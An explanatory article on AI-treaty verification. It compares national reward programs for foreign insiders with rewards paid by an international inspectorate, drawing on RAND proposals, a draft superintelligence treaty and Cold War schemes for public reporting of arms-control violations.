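# Rewards for AI insiders who report treaty violations: national bounties compared with an international inspectorate

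## Reward offers, AI insiders and treaty verification

Rewards for reporting treaty violations are payments, often with protection or resettlement abroad, to people who reveal that a state has broken an international agreement. The idea has come up in discussions of artificial intelligence because some researchers want states to agree on limits for the most powerful AI systems. Much of the activity such an agreement would limit takes place inside data centers, out of sight of satellites, but the people who work there could report it. It is an open question whether anyone should pay them, and whether the payer should be a rival government or a neutral body set up by the treaty.

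Suppose a group of countries has agreed not to train any AI system beyond a fixed amount of computing power without outside safety tests. An engineer in one of them works at a data center that the government has declared to the other parties, along with the work done there. The declaration leaves out a job that has been training a new model on several thousand chips for months, well past the limit. The engineer has seen the schedules and could report the job to a rival government, also a party to the treaty, which has advertised millions of dollars and asylum for information on foreign AI programs. The engineer could instead go to the treaty's inspectorate, the international organization that checks whether the parties comply. It takes confidential reports and may pay for them too.

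The engineer is an insider, a person with direct knowledge of an AI program. Researchers, officials, data-center workers and suppliers are also insiders. The rival government offers a national reward, meaning money, and often asylum, from one government to people in another country for information it wants. The inspectorate offers a treaty-body reward, meaning money, and often protection, from an international organization for evidence of a violation. An insider who deliberately reports the violation to either office is a whistleblower. However, dealing with a foreign government can gradually become recruitment, in which a foreign intelligence service persuades someone to supply it with secrets.

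An inspectorate and a rival government would want different information from an insider. An inspectorate needs to know which site and chips are involved, when the run began and roughly how large it is, so that it can justify a challenge inspection. This is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, made at another party's request or because of credible information. The inspectorate has no use for the model itself. A rival government wants the same evidence, perhaps badly, since it may have been holding back its own program because of the treaty. But it would also gain from the training code, the model's weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), the names of the best researchers and the weak points in the building's security, none of which it needs to show a breach.

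An existing offer gives some idea of how wide a national request can be. Rewards for Justice, the best-known national program, is a US State Department scheme that has paid since 1984 for information on terrorism, election interference, hostile cyber activity and other threats to the United States. By its own count it has paid over $250 million to more than 125 people, and it can relocate sources and their families. On November 6, 2026 it offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US offers reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran*, the request covered facilities, equipment and "associated personnel, such as those in the scientific community", as well as the movement of any of these. The announcement did not specify what would earn the full sum, according to the agency report in Deccan Chronicle's *US Offers $20 Million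 Reward for Info on Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2026). The United States and Iran were at war, so the offer is a poor guide to what a government would ask for under a working AI treaty. A government could write a narrower offer, though it would still have reasons not to.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on what insiders may report to a treaty's verifiers. This working paper for RAND, an American policy research institute, is the most detailed treatment of how insiders might help to check an AI agreement. The parties would agree in advance on what an employee may disclose. Employees could describe the violation and provide leads for further investigation, but they could hand over models, data or code only through technology that keeps the contents confidential.

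### What a treaty might forbid, and who would know

Verification is how parties to a treaty check that the others comply, and what they must check depends on the agreement. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues sort possible AI agreements into five types: states might transfer knowledge, transfer resources such as chips, pool resources, prepare for emergencies, or regulate AI development and deployment under shared rules. An insider could expose cheating on several of these, for instance by revealing the misuse of chips that another state had supplied. Insiders are most clearly needed where shared rules limit what data centers compute. Harack and colleagues think that states could not verify such rules today but could after five years of serious effort.

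The rules could take many forms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses a cap on training as a test case because the size of a training run is sometimes a rough proxy for the risk of the resulting system. Baker and colleagues add that states might have to test their most advanced models regularly for dangers to international security, halt work on a model while its risks remain unmanageable, publish the existence of every such model, or restrict models built for military use. All of these rules concern large-scale work, by which Baker and colleagues mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They doubt that checks relying on people would catch small-scale use of an advanced model, since so few people need to take part.

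In their scheme, every organization that owns or uses computing on that scale would declare its clusters (large groups of chips under one owner's control) and what it does with them. Verifiers would check that the declarations are true and complete. A cheating state can therefore break the rules in a declared activity, run an undeclared activity on a cluster the verifiers know about, or build a cluster they do not know about. Each method exposes the secret to different people.

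| Violation | Insiders who would probably know |
|---|---|
| A declaration is false, or the declared work breaks the rules | Researchers and engineers on the declared project, who could notice a false account of where a model came from or how it scored on tests; officials who ordered or coordinated the deception; specialists who fooled the monitoring equipment |
| Hidden use of a known cluster | Researchers and engineers on the hidden project, or on a lawful project altered to cover for it; staff who manage or oversee the cluster; the officials responsible; specialists who fooled the monitoring equipment |
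| An undeclared cluster | All the project staff and officials above, plus construction, maintenance and security workers; suppliers of chips, power and other equipment; the people who designed and set up the cluster; finance, procurement and legal staff; anyone who diverted chips or broke their locks |

The engineer at the start belongs in the middle row. The bottom row is by far the longest, because constructing a secret building takes many people. Attempts to hide the building can add even more. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that puts a data center underwater to escape satellites. It may have to hire one of the few companies that have done this before, and that company's employees would then join the list. People in the bottom row know less, though. An electrician may know that a hall full of chips exists without knowing that anyone was supposed to declare it or what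 the chips are computing.

An insider can expose a violation without recognizing it, so that gap matters less than it seems. A verifier can show employees the part of the declaration that covers their own work, or ask them for facts that should match it. If a team lead remembers using twice as many chips as the declaration shows, the verifier can investigate the discrepancy even if the team lead never suspected a violation.

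The specialists needed to defeat monitoring hardware are an unusual case because there are few of them. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, counting graduate students, and thought that the handful of groups that are very good at attacking hardware know one another. A verifier might be able to identify most of the leading specialists and give each a chance to report.

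Rules on research would be harder to police by any method than rules on large training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that only data centers and chips leave a notable physical footprint, and research needs relatively few chips. This makes insiders more valuable as sources, but a small project has fewer of them.

### Three ways of checking through people

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, and all make use of the fact that large groups find it hard to keep a secret.

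The whistleblower program is the layer closest to the treaty-body reward. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, define one as a central office that receives, processes and investigates tips and gives people incentives to send them, such as payment or protection. In the version Baker and colleagues describe, the inspected state cooperates by letting employees see some of their employer's claims and meet the verifiers regularly in person, so that no one employee's visit stands out.

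Inspectors interview personnel to find unintentional disclosures, such as inconsistencies between their accounts. Colluding employees could agree on a story, and interviews would then work only if they told it badly. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend building them because governments could abuse them.

National intelligence is the remaining layer. It includes human intelligence (information a state obtains from people), intercepted signals and cyber operations. A national reward belongs here, even though it may target the same engineer a whistleblower program is meant to reach. The large advantage of intelligence work is that it can succeed when the suspected state refuses to cooperate. States also have decades of practice at it. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked inspectorate for nuclear material,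 has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own efforts. They also warn that authorizing an international agency to spy would expose states to new risks, whereas states already spy on each other. A country with a weak intelligence service could rely on a stronger one. In an agreement that included the United States and China, for example, it might trust each to watch the other out of self-interest.

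Their comparison of the three is cautious:

- Whistleblower programs are relatively simple, have precedents and are ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work, since that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are.
- Interviews are also simple and have precedents. Their weakness is that accomplices may be able to lie undetected.
- National intelligence has precedents and a state may be able to do it alone. It is more adversarial, third parties find it harder to verify, and its effectiveness is unclear as well.

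A year earlier, Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic, judging that whistleblower programs and interviews were "likely to be effective" and had strong precedent. Neither their judgment nor the more cautious one rests on a trial in an AI setting, but the cautious one seems better founded. Much of the precedent comes from domestic cases, in which an employee reports a company to a state that wants the information. In a treaty case, the state may be the violator. It has a security service and can restrict the secret to a small group that it has vetted and monitors. Automation may shrink that group further as AI systems take over engineering work, although Baker and colleagues expect people to remain as leaders, overseers and data center workers.

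Harack and colleagues are doubtful about national methods for a different reason. They class intelligence operations, such as satellite imaging, as unilateral techniques, which need no cooperation from the other state. They consider these techniques of limited use for verifying rules on computation, because a state cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of what another state is computing. Satellites can locate a data center, but an insider who came forward would be one of the few sources on what was happening inside it, so both national governments and an international inspectorate might pay a good deal for that person's information.

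The personnel and technical layers of verification are not substitutes for each other. A state that wanted to defeat security features on its chips would need people to find or design the flaw, tamper with the hardware, or slip an altered design into production, and any of them could report it. A whistleblower office does not need the years of research and development that the technical layers still require.

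### Where matters stand

No treaty of this kind is in force as of December 2026, so there is no AI inspectorate and no reward from a treaty body. One proposal, the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would protect individuals who provide evidence of dangerous AI activities, give them confidential and optionally anonymous channels, and void any contract terms meant to silence them. Credible information could lead to a challenge inspection. Parties would also use their national technical means (a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites) and promise not to interfere with each other's.

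*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also proposes payments and suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Its model for the payments is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Beri and Baker recommend a similar percentage, and think an international program could discourage cheating on an AI agreement by making discovery more likely. Baker and colleagues cite the SEC along with the US tax authority and the commodity futures regulator, all domestic agencies of one country. No arms-control inspectorate publicly runs a reward program that the proposals could have copied, though it is harder to rule out that one has quietly paid an informant.

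National reward programs exist, but no government appears to have publicly offered a reward specifically to AI insiders. The law behind Rewards for Justice, in the U.S. Code's *Department of State rewards program* section, lists fifteen grounds for payment, and none of them mentions AI. The Iranian nuclear offer plausibly falls under this law, because the law's definition of terrorism includes acts that substantially help a state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. The law has no equivalent clause for forbidden AI training runs. Congress could add one, as it did for hacking for a foreign government in 2017, election interference in 2021, hostage-taking in 2022 and stolen public assets in 2024.

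Recent offers concerning China have sought information about suspects. In March 2025 the program offered up to $15 million for information on four Chinese nationals in a case involving US-origin electronics that reached suppliers of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Rewards for Justice* (2025) announcement. In October 2026 it offered up to $10 million for help finding Zhang Yu, whom US prosecutors accuse of hacking, according to the Chinese-language newspaper 星島日報's *「正義賞金」懸賞千萬 緝拿中國黑客* (2026). The CIA's public appeals to Chinese citizens are a separate matter because they invite people to contact an intelligence service, not to report a treaty breach.

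Neither national bounties nor an international inspectorate is in place for AI, so much of the evidence on how they would work has to come from nuclear, chemical and biological arms control and from the current intelligence rivalry between the United States and China. This evidence is an imperfect fit because enriching uranium can leave traces that an inspector may find years later, while a state that has trained a forbidden model can move it to another country on a few disks and return the chips to lawful work the same day.

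## The case for national rewards aimed at a rival's AI program

If a state can hide a forbidden model within a day, there is little time to act on a tip. It is therefore valuable for a reward program to start quickly and reach widely, and national programs can do both. A government could publish an offer as soon as its own law allowed, and could address it to people in countries that have made no commitments and would never admit an inspector.

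Nobody appears to have made the full case in print for national rewards aimed at a rival's AI program, so a defender has to assemble it from work on related subjects. Baker and colleagues discuss national intelligence as one layer of verification. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats espionage as a state's first move against a rival's threatening AI project. The closest thing to a proposal is in the commentary to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The commentary suggests that states could offer researchers asylum and money for reporting violations, but warns that payment "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries".

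### Acting without the rival's consent

The whistleblower office that Baker and colleagues propose relies on the state it monitors to let employees meet the verifiers. Verifiers could run a program without that help, but it would probably be less effective. A state that decides to cheat can stop cooperating, or keep cooperating but send only staff it trusts. A national reward doesn't depend on the rival's cooperation, although the rival can still try to stop its people from responding to the offer.

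Acting on a tip through the treaty may also require the rival's consent. Under the draft agreement, inspectors may enter a suspected site only if the treaty's Executive Council agrees by consensus, and the council's first members would be the United States and China. On a plain reading, either could block an inspection of its own data centers. The drafters expect both powers to want to reach their own conclusions. The draft therefore gives each an independent verification effort, built on its existing intelligence services, and requires the treaty's technical body to send both of them everything it learns, unfiltered. If the engineer's report of a hidden training job went to Washington, American officials could weigh it, ask allies about it and impose sanctions without a vote that China could veto. They would still need the treaty to send in inspectors, the step most likely to settle the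 matter.

Countries outside the treaty are a harder problem for an inspectorate, which has no right of entry there. The drafters think that if only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably undo the agreement within a couple of years. Their text encourages the parties to look for dangerous AI work in non-member countries but does not require it. A national reward could reach insiders in these countries, since a technician there could answer the same advertisement as an engineer in China.

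A government can also offer rewards before a treaty exists. Baker and colleagues expect a third-party verifier to take longer to set up than a bilateral arrangement, and states would first have to agree on having one. Nobody can report a treaty violation until a treaty exists, so an early offer would buy ordinary intelligence about a rival's AI program, but that could still help the treaty later. The parties to the draft agreement would have to find the AI chips that already exist, and the drafters doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. A government that had spent two years collecting reports on who owned which clusters could compare those reports with the first declarations.

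Hendrycks and colleagues describe a situation in which the treaty may never come. They expect rival powers to deter each other from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and they think this can work "without lengthy treaty negotiations". Each power has to know what the other is doing, so they consider espionage stabilizing. They also consider verification stabilizing, and favor inspections so that states "need not rely on espionage alone". Their argument concerns spying in general. Applying it to advertised rewards is an inference, though a small one if a government lacks a source inside the rival's program.

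Other methods may well leave that gap. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary on their plan, a state that watches only chips and data centers can miss progress that comes from better algorithms, model designs or use of data. Its example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had spent considerably less on R1 than American companies spent on their leading models, and its developers partly credited better algorithms. A researcher on the project could have quickly explained those algorithms, which satellites can't photograph, but the explanation would have gone well beyond what a treaty needs.

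### What a government already has

The simplest advantage of national rewards is money. Rewards for Justice's published totals average about $2 million per recipient, and the Iranian nuclear offer is up to ten times that. An inspectorate funded by its members would have to ask the states it inspects for such sums.

Governments are also better placed to check a tip. A major power can compare an engineer's account with satellite pictures, intercepted messages and shipping records soon after it arrives. Baker and colleagues point out that a third-party verifier would lack a major state's intelligence capabilities, though states could share what they find. The International Atomic Energy Agency's record of learning from national intelligence services supports their point. Examples cited in the superintelligence agreement proposal include satellite images and documents that states supplied about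 Iran's undeclared enrichment, and intelligence that led the agency to demand a special inspection in North Korea. These cases are good evidence that governments find things inspectors miss, but weaker evidence for rewards, because none of them shows that an advertised payment produced the lead.

The draft agreement's technical body would rely mainly on intelligence from the parties. Its drafters considered requiring the body to build intelligence services good enough to reassure states, but rejected this as unprecedented and unnecessary. They thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would be such a grave threat that states already have strong reasons to watch anyone capable of building it. For the same reason, the draft does not require the parties to spy. It would create a division to receive what they find, and that division would have to convince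 intelligence services that sharing a report would not expose how they got the information.

The argument from motive is convincing for the United States and China, but less so for a small country that signs the same treaty and has no agency that could find a hidden cluster. Such a country would have to trust the two rivals to watch each other, as Baker and colleagues suggest. That arrangement would fail if both rivals wanted looser rules, or if each stayed quiet about the other's violations to keep its own hidden. A third power with good intelligence services would make such a bargain harder to sustain.

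An informant may need a new country more than money, and a government can offer one, while a treaty body has no territory. The draft agreement therefore leaves asylum, travel documents and safe transit to the parties. The drafters see the 1951 Refugee Convention, which protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, as a possible basis for asylum, but think states might have to amend or supplement it before AI whistleblowers clearly qualified. A single government can deal with the problem in its own law. In 1949 Congress let the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year, along with their immediate families, on grounds of national security or intelligence. In 1992 it made up to 750 visas available to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states who had expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced fields. Those scientists did not have to report anything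 to qualify. A rival might fear losing researchers as well as secrets to an AI reward.

### From the offer to the payment

A national reward involves six steps: legal authority, a public offer, contact with the informant, vetting, payment and relocation. A short 1955 US law covers most of them. The law, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code (*War and National Defense*), offers up to $500,000 for original information about atomic weapons, plutonium or enriched uranium that someone has illegally made or acquired in the United States or brought into the country. It also rewards information about attempts and conspiracies to do so and, since 1974, about illegal exports.

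Congress tied the Atomic Weapons Rewards Act of 1955 to American territory, so a foreign engineer who exposed a weapons program at home would earn nothing under it unless the information also concerned, say, a plot to smuggle a bomb into the United States. The act's procedures are a useful model, but its scope is too narrow. A legislature that wanted reports on foreign AI programs would have to authorize rewards for them explicitly. It could limit the rewards to reports of undeclared clusters, false declarations and training beyond the treaty's limit, and exclude payment for model weights or code.

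A public offer describes the information wanted, the maximum reward and how to get in touch. Newspapers then spread it at no cost to the government. The October 2026 offer over an accused Chinese hacker reached readers in northern Thailand when the Chiang Rai Times covered it in *US Offers $10M Bounty for Accused Chinese Hacker* (Tomas, 2026).

Making contact is probably the most dangerous step for the engineer. Baker and colleagues warn that the usual tools for private communication, including Tor (software that hides who is talking to whom online), do not protect people who work under video surveillance or on compromised computers. They prefer visits to a building that the verifiers have secured, but those visits require the rival government's cooperation, which a national reward does not depend on. Tor may still be good enough for employees whom nobody watches closely, which probably helps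 the electricians more than the lead researchers. A lead researcher might have to wait for a conference abroad to make contact.

The 1955 act leaves decisions on rewards to the Attorney General, who originally had to consult the Atomic Energy Commission. An AI program would need a similar adviser to judge whether the chips an engineer describes could have done the reported work in the time available. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation, because a reward otherwise tempts people to invent violations, and governments have believed false defectors before, as they did over Iraq. An AI violation may never be confirmed, because the schedules the engineer saw could be the only remaining trace of a computing job that ended months ago. A government could pay a modest sum for a plausible lead and the rest on confirmation, so that it would lose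 less to fabricators and honest informants would still receive something.

**Payment.** The President must approve any reward of $50,000 or more under the 1955 act. The money comes from intelligence funds through the Director of National Intelligence, who has taken over the role the act gave to the Director of Central Intelligence. The $500,000 limit has not changed since 1955, when it was worth roughly $6 million in today's money. The act sets no minimum. No court may review the Attorney General's decision, which keeps secret evidence out of court but leaves informants with nobody to complain to if they think the government has broken its promise.

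Under the 1955 act, the Secretary of State, the Attorney General and the intelligence director may jointly admit a foreign informant and the informant's immediate family for permanent residence, regardless of the ordinary immigration rules. But the U.S. Code allows this only after the information has led to an award. That order would not suit the engineer, whose employer would notice an absence within a day and who could not wait for the President's signature. A government serious about AI informants would have to move the family first, perhaps under the 1949 provision for defectors, and decide about the money afterwards.

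### Why advertise at all?

A state can collect intelligence without announcing what it wants to buy. The CIA already looks for this kind of information. In a May 2025 interview reported in Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says*, Michael Ellis put China first among the agency's targets and spoke of helping American companies keep a decisive lead in areas such as AI and chips. An intelligence officer can choose a researcher, study that person for months and approach them quietly. If secret recruitment worked well enough, a public offer would mostly add problems. It attracts cranks and hoaxers, shows the rival's security service what the government does not know, and may provoke the rival, as Chinese reactions to the CIA's public appeals suggest.

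Secret recruitment has become harder, however. Ellis told Axios that Cold War techniques of human intelligence are now much harder to use successfully, partly because of adversaries' surveillance technology. According to AI Frontiers, Chinese AI labs are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. The leading firms have close ties to the government and must assist it on request, and the government faces few restrictions on domestic surveillance. The same surveillance could catch a volunteer, but a volunteer knows the local routines, can choose when to act, and may need to send only one message, while a recruited agent would need months of meetings.

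An intelligence officer also needs to know whom to approach. Researchers are fairly easy to list: Baker and colleagues count 287 people in the published credits for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 in those for Google's first Gemini models. Few such lists include the people who build, guard, repair and supply data centers, and there are far more of them. The paper proposing the superintelligence agreement puts the workforce of the most relevant AI hardware companies alone at around a million. Recruiting is harder still at an undeclared cluster, because a government that does not know the building exists cannot know whose staff to approach. But the electrician who wired the hall knows about it, and an advertisement can tell the electrician that someone wants to hear about such halls and that the owner may have had a duty to declare this one.

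This is the strongest reply to the objection, especially for secret buildings. A public offer adds less for a hidden computing job at a declared data center, because a foreign intelligence service can work out who the senior engineers are.

The other reply is that rewards deter cheating. Officials planning a violation know that foreign services are looking, but they can convince themselves that their own security is good enough. A published reward gives every accomplice a reason to reconsider, and the officials know it. The draft agreement relies on the same effect, since its drafters think the mere possibility of whistleblowing discourages violations. Suppose that 300 people know about a hidden project, and that each has a 0.1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. If a large reward raised each person's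 chance to 0.5%, the chance of at least one report would rise to about 78%.

The figures are invented, and real accomplices are not independent. The same security service has screened them all, and they may share loyalties or fears. A state that took the offer seriously could also shrink the group. With 50 people, each with a 0.5% chance of reporting, the chance of a report falls to about 22%. But a project that has to run on 50 trusted people may be slow or impossible, which would benefit the other parties even if nobody claimed the money. A reward from an inspectorate could deter in the same way, provided that the inspectorate existed and people in the violating state could reach it.

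Deterrence also requires the rival to believe that informants get paid, and a government can hardly name them as proof. Rewards for Justice can at least publish its totals. A reward offer for AI informants would start with no record of payments, so the first engineer to respond would have to judge the promise by how Rewards for Justice had treated informants in terrorism cases.

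## The case for rewards paid by an international inspectorate

An inspectorate would have no record of payments either, and probably less money to promise. Its advantage is that, if the treaty allowed it, the engineer could describe the hidden training job to an inspector without breaking any law, because the engineer's own government would have agreed to such reports in advance. American arms-control thinkers worked out this idea, which they called "inspection by the people", in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

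### Inspection by the people

*Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), a study directed by the Columbia University industrial engineer Seymour Melman, examined how inspectors might police a broad ban on making missiles and nuclear weapons. It acknowledged that aerial photographs would miss missiles already mounted in well-concealed positions, that inspectors had no reliable way to confirm how many weapons a country had made in the past, and that a cheat could choose among many fuels and electronic parts. Because the weapons and their parts were hard to find, Melman proposed relying on the people who knew about them. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's larger countries and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 years of labor. With so many people involved, a single defector could expose the effort. The same reasoning applies to AI, though a hidden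 training run might need hundreds of people where a missile program needed thousands.

Lewis Bohn, who wrote a RAND memorandum on the idea in 1956, reached it independently of Melman. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn included it in a proposed revision of the UN Charter. The physicist Leo Szilard, who had helped to start the American atomic bomb project, used it in his satirical story *The Voice of the Dolphins* (1961), in which Russian scientists propose it to the Americans at a disarmament conference in 1987. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, revived the idea and described the earlier versions during the first US-Soviet talks on limiting strategic weapons. The physicist Joseph Rotblat did the same after the Cold War in *Societal Verification* (1993), which quotes the text that Clark and Sohn wanted in the Charter.

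The early proposals agreed that reports should go to an international body, but not on who should pay for them.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who receives the report | Protection for the informant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melman | Nobody; citizens have a duty to report | The inspectorate, by post | Automatic protection by the inspectorate, which could include temporary security and help in moving abroad |
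| Bohn | He favored rewards, financial and otherwise | The international control agency, by telephone | Anonymous calls that would work despite wiretaps |
| Clark and Sohn | The United Nations, under rules made by the General Assembly | A UN Inspection Service | Asylum for informants and their families, and a ban on penalizing them |
| Szilard | The informant's own government | An International Control Commission, at offices in every city | The right to leave with family and money, or regular checks on those who stay |

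Clark and Sohn's version is the closest precedent for rewards paid by a treaty body. Melman mostly added practical measures. He wanted the inspectorate to have guaranteed radio and television time and newspaper space, so that it could explain which activities were suspicious, such as machining parts to the extreme precision that missile gyroscopes need. The inspectorate would also constantly mail itself letters and packages from all over the country. If one arrived opened, or never arrived, the inspectors would know that someone was interfering with reports. An AI inspectorate could test its reporting website in the same way.

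Melman did not think his method would work everywhere. A government that ruled by terror could force people to keep quiet even about a program they hated, and he expected inspectors in the Soviet sphere to get little help from the public. He hoped repeated invitations to cooperate might slowly change that.

### Governments that reward their own citizens

Under Szilard's plan, each government rewards its own citizens for reporting that government's violations to the international commission, whereas in the two designs in the AI debate, either a rival government or the inspectorate pays.

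In the story, the Soviet leader speaks to the nation on radio and television after signing the treaty. He explains why the country wants to keep the agreement and says any secret violation must be the work of overzealous subordinates. He calls reporting a violation a patriotic duty and promises that the Soviet government will pay $1 million for it, roughly $11 million in today's money. An informant can go to one of the commission's offices with the whole family and make a statement. If the commission finds that the statement reveals a violation, the government must immediately deposit the $1 million with the commission. The government can recover the money only by proving the information wrong.

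The informant may then emigrate. An informant who stays must report to the commission every six months to show that they have not been arrested or shot, and collects an installment of the award at each visit. Arresting or shooting an informant counts as a new violation, and reporting it also earns $1 million.

It is hard to call citizens foreign agents for accepting money that their own government publicly offered. The weakness of this arrangement is that the violating government has to pay. A government caught deliberately hiding bombs might refuse to hand over the deposit, although refusing would be close to an admission.

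Szilard meant the idea seriously, and submitted a version in his own voice to one of the Pugwash meetings, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. In *On Disarmament*, Szilard (1961) thought the plan ought to work well in the United States, with the award paid from a presidential contingency fund and exempt from income tax. But he saw two difficulties that the story passes over. If nobody had hidden any bombs, people would tire of looking for them. Soviet citizens would also be confused by the speech, because they would find it hard to believe that a subordinate agency could act against the government's orders.

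His answer, at least for the United States, was a game. The government would appoint committees of three to seven people and order each to hide a bomb or rocket. The committees could lie, cheat and threaten to protect the secret, and members would earn a yearly bonus equal to their salary for as long as the weapon stayed hidden. Each committee would write an account of how it had hidden the weapon, which the government would lodge with the commission in a numbered, sealed envelope, among others that held only blank paper. Citizens would earn a substantial reward for reporting a hidden weapon. If the government could not match a reported weapon to an envelope, the weapon was a violation rather than part of the game. From time to time other countries could open, say, fifty envelopes at random to see what share still described a hidden weapon.

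The game would measure how long a secret lasts. Szilard reasoned that a real violator could hide weapons no better than the committees did in the game. If citizens found half of the hidden weapons in the game each year, a violator with ten weapons, each with the same independent chance of being found, would have a 0.5¹⁰ chance, about 0.1%, of keeping all ten secret for a year.

A government could try the same thing with AI by running decoy training jobs and lodging sealed descriptions of them with the inspectorate. That would give a rough estimate of how well a whistleblower program works, which Baker and colleagues say nobody knows. The estimate would probably be too high, because a decoy job breaks no rule, so the government has less reason to restrict it to its most loyal staff or to punish the person who reports it.

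Szilard also assumed that the world would have disarmed almost completely, leaving no military secrets to protect. For the stage before that, the conference in his story considers letting governments inspect informants while they pass on information, so that nobody reveals where the permitted rockets are. This would keep the locations secret but probably frighten off the informants. An AI treaty would have the same problem permanently, because models and training code would remain secret, so the modern designs have needed a different solution.

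### Willing informants and false reports

Portnoy set four conditions for a system of public reporting. Enough people must be willing to report, and they must have a safe way to do so. They must also be likely to learn of a violation and recognize it as one. The authority that receives the reports must be able to judge whether they are true.

Portnoy thought willingness to report was the hardest to secure, and he doubted that rewards would help much. He found it difficult to imagine how anyone could deliver the money, or protect the informant's right to travel, against the wishes of a hostile government. Szilard's deposit is a partial answer, since the commission would hold the money and notice if the informant disappeared. Portnoy also expected little from laws that make silence a crime, because people who face contradictory government policies tend to do nothing. He put more faith in persuading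 people that the agreement served their own interests and their country's.

Whether Portnoy's third condition is met depends on what the treaty forbids. He thought that thousands of people would have to know about a missile build-up large enough to upset the balance of power. But he thought a few scientists and politicians could evade a total ban on nuclear weapons by assembling three or four suitcase-sized warheads. An AI treaty that caps large training runs is closer to the first case than one that bans a line of research is.

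False reports could come from people who were honestly mistaken, or from a government trying to bury true reports. Portnoy also worried that ambiguous reports could set off one crisis after another. He looked to the European Commission on Human Rights as a precedent, since it then screened individuals' complaints against governments. It had received over 4,600 applications since 1953 and rejected about 4,400 without asking the accused government to comment. It rejected some 150 more after hearing from the government, and only about 18 cases went on to a court or a committee of ministers.

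For arms control, Portnoy proposed passing each report to the accused country's adversary, which would compare it with satellite photographs and other intelligence and drop it if it looked baseless. The accused government would have to answer the remaining reports, with documents or an on-site inspection if necessary, and could face sanctions if it failed to do so. This would give an inspectorate the intelligence it lacks but make it somewhat less neutral. If the engineer had chosen the inspectorate to avoid dealing with Washington, Washington would still judge the report first. Portnoy recognized that an adversary might demand an inspection that the accused saw as a pretext for espionage. He therefore wanted public reporting to start as a supplement to other methods and to be relied on more heavily only as the parties gained confidence in the procedure.

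Rotblat proposed a treaty clause requiring states to make reporting both a right and a duty under national law. He was writing about a world without nuclear weapons. He thought technical inspection that was 90–95% effective would be good enough for other arms but not for nuclear weapons, because a state that kept even a few warheads could blackmail the rest. He thought money might sometimes be useful, but that people should report out of moral obligation and that rewards beyond expenses could encourage false reports.

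He suggested three safeguards:

- The authority would disregard anonymous reports.
- It would check the informant's good faith before acting.
- It might penalize reports that were deliberately false.

The first safeguard seems too strict for AI. Inspectors can check a tip without knowing who sent it if it names a building, a hall of chips and the dates of a job, and the people who know most would often be the most afraid to give their names. The other two safeguards fit well with rewards, since anyone who wants payment must eventually be identifiable to someone.

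These ideas lost favor later in the 1960s. Bansak (2012), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, attributes this to the intensifying Cold War and notes that reconnaissance satellites arrived at the same time and shifted the focus of verification. Hidden computing is harder to detect by satellite than missile silos are, so the case for asking people to report violations is stronger for AI than it was for the weapons of the 1970s.

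### From a tip to an inspection

The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book warning that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction, includes a draft treaty. The treaty's Article X protects employees, contractors, officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk because of them. Informants must act in good faith and provide credible information about an actual, attempted or planned violation. Because planned violations count, the engineer could report the training job before it began.

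*Article X* requires countries to prevent the dismissal, blacklisting, threatening, prosecution, visa cancellation, imprisonment and violent treatment of informants. Mistreating an informant or revealing an informant's identity without authorization violates the treaty. Like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's later draft, *Article X* voids contract terms meant to silence informants and leaves asylum and travel documents to the member countries. Leaving asylum to countries spares the inspectorate a role that inspectors have refused before. During the search for Iraq's weapons, Hans Blix refused to run a "defection agency".

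*Article X* promises "incentives" but does not specify a payment. It would be a sound legal basis for a reward paid by the treaty body, but the reward would have to be added.

A tip would reach an inspection in several steps:

1. The engineer reports through a confidential channel, anonymously if preferred. The inspectorate runs one channel, and each country runs its own, connected to it.
2. A division of the inspectorate combines the report with what countries have found for themselves.
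3. The Executive Council asks for more information, proposes an inspection or drops the matter. A country can also request an inspection directly.
4. A majority of the council must approve the inspection.
5. The host country must grant access within 24 hours. Until then the site may be under surveillance, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving it.
6. Inspectors acceptable to both the inspected country and the requesting country carry out the visit, and pass on only what is relevant to the treaty.

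The inspectorate may carry out no more than 20 such inspections a year in any one country, unless a majority of the council changes the limit.

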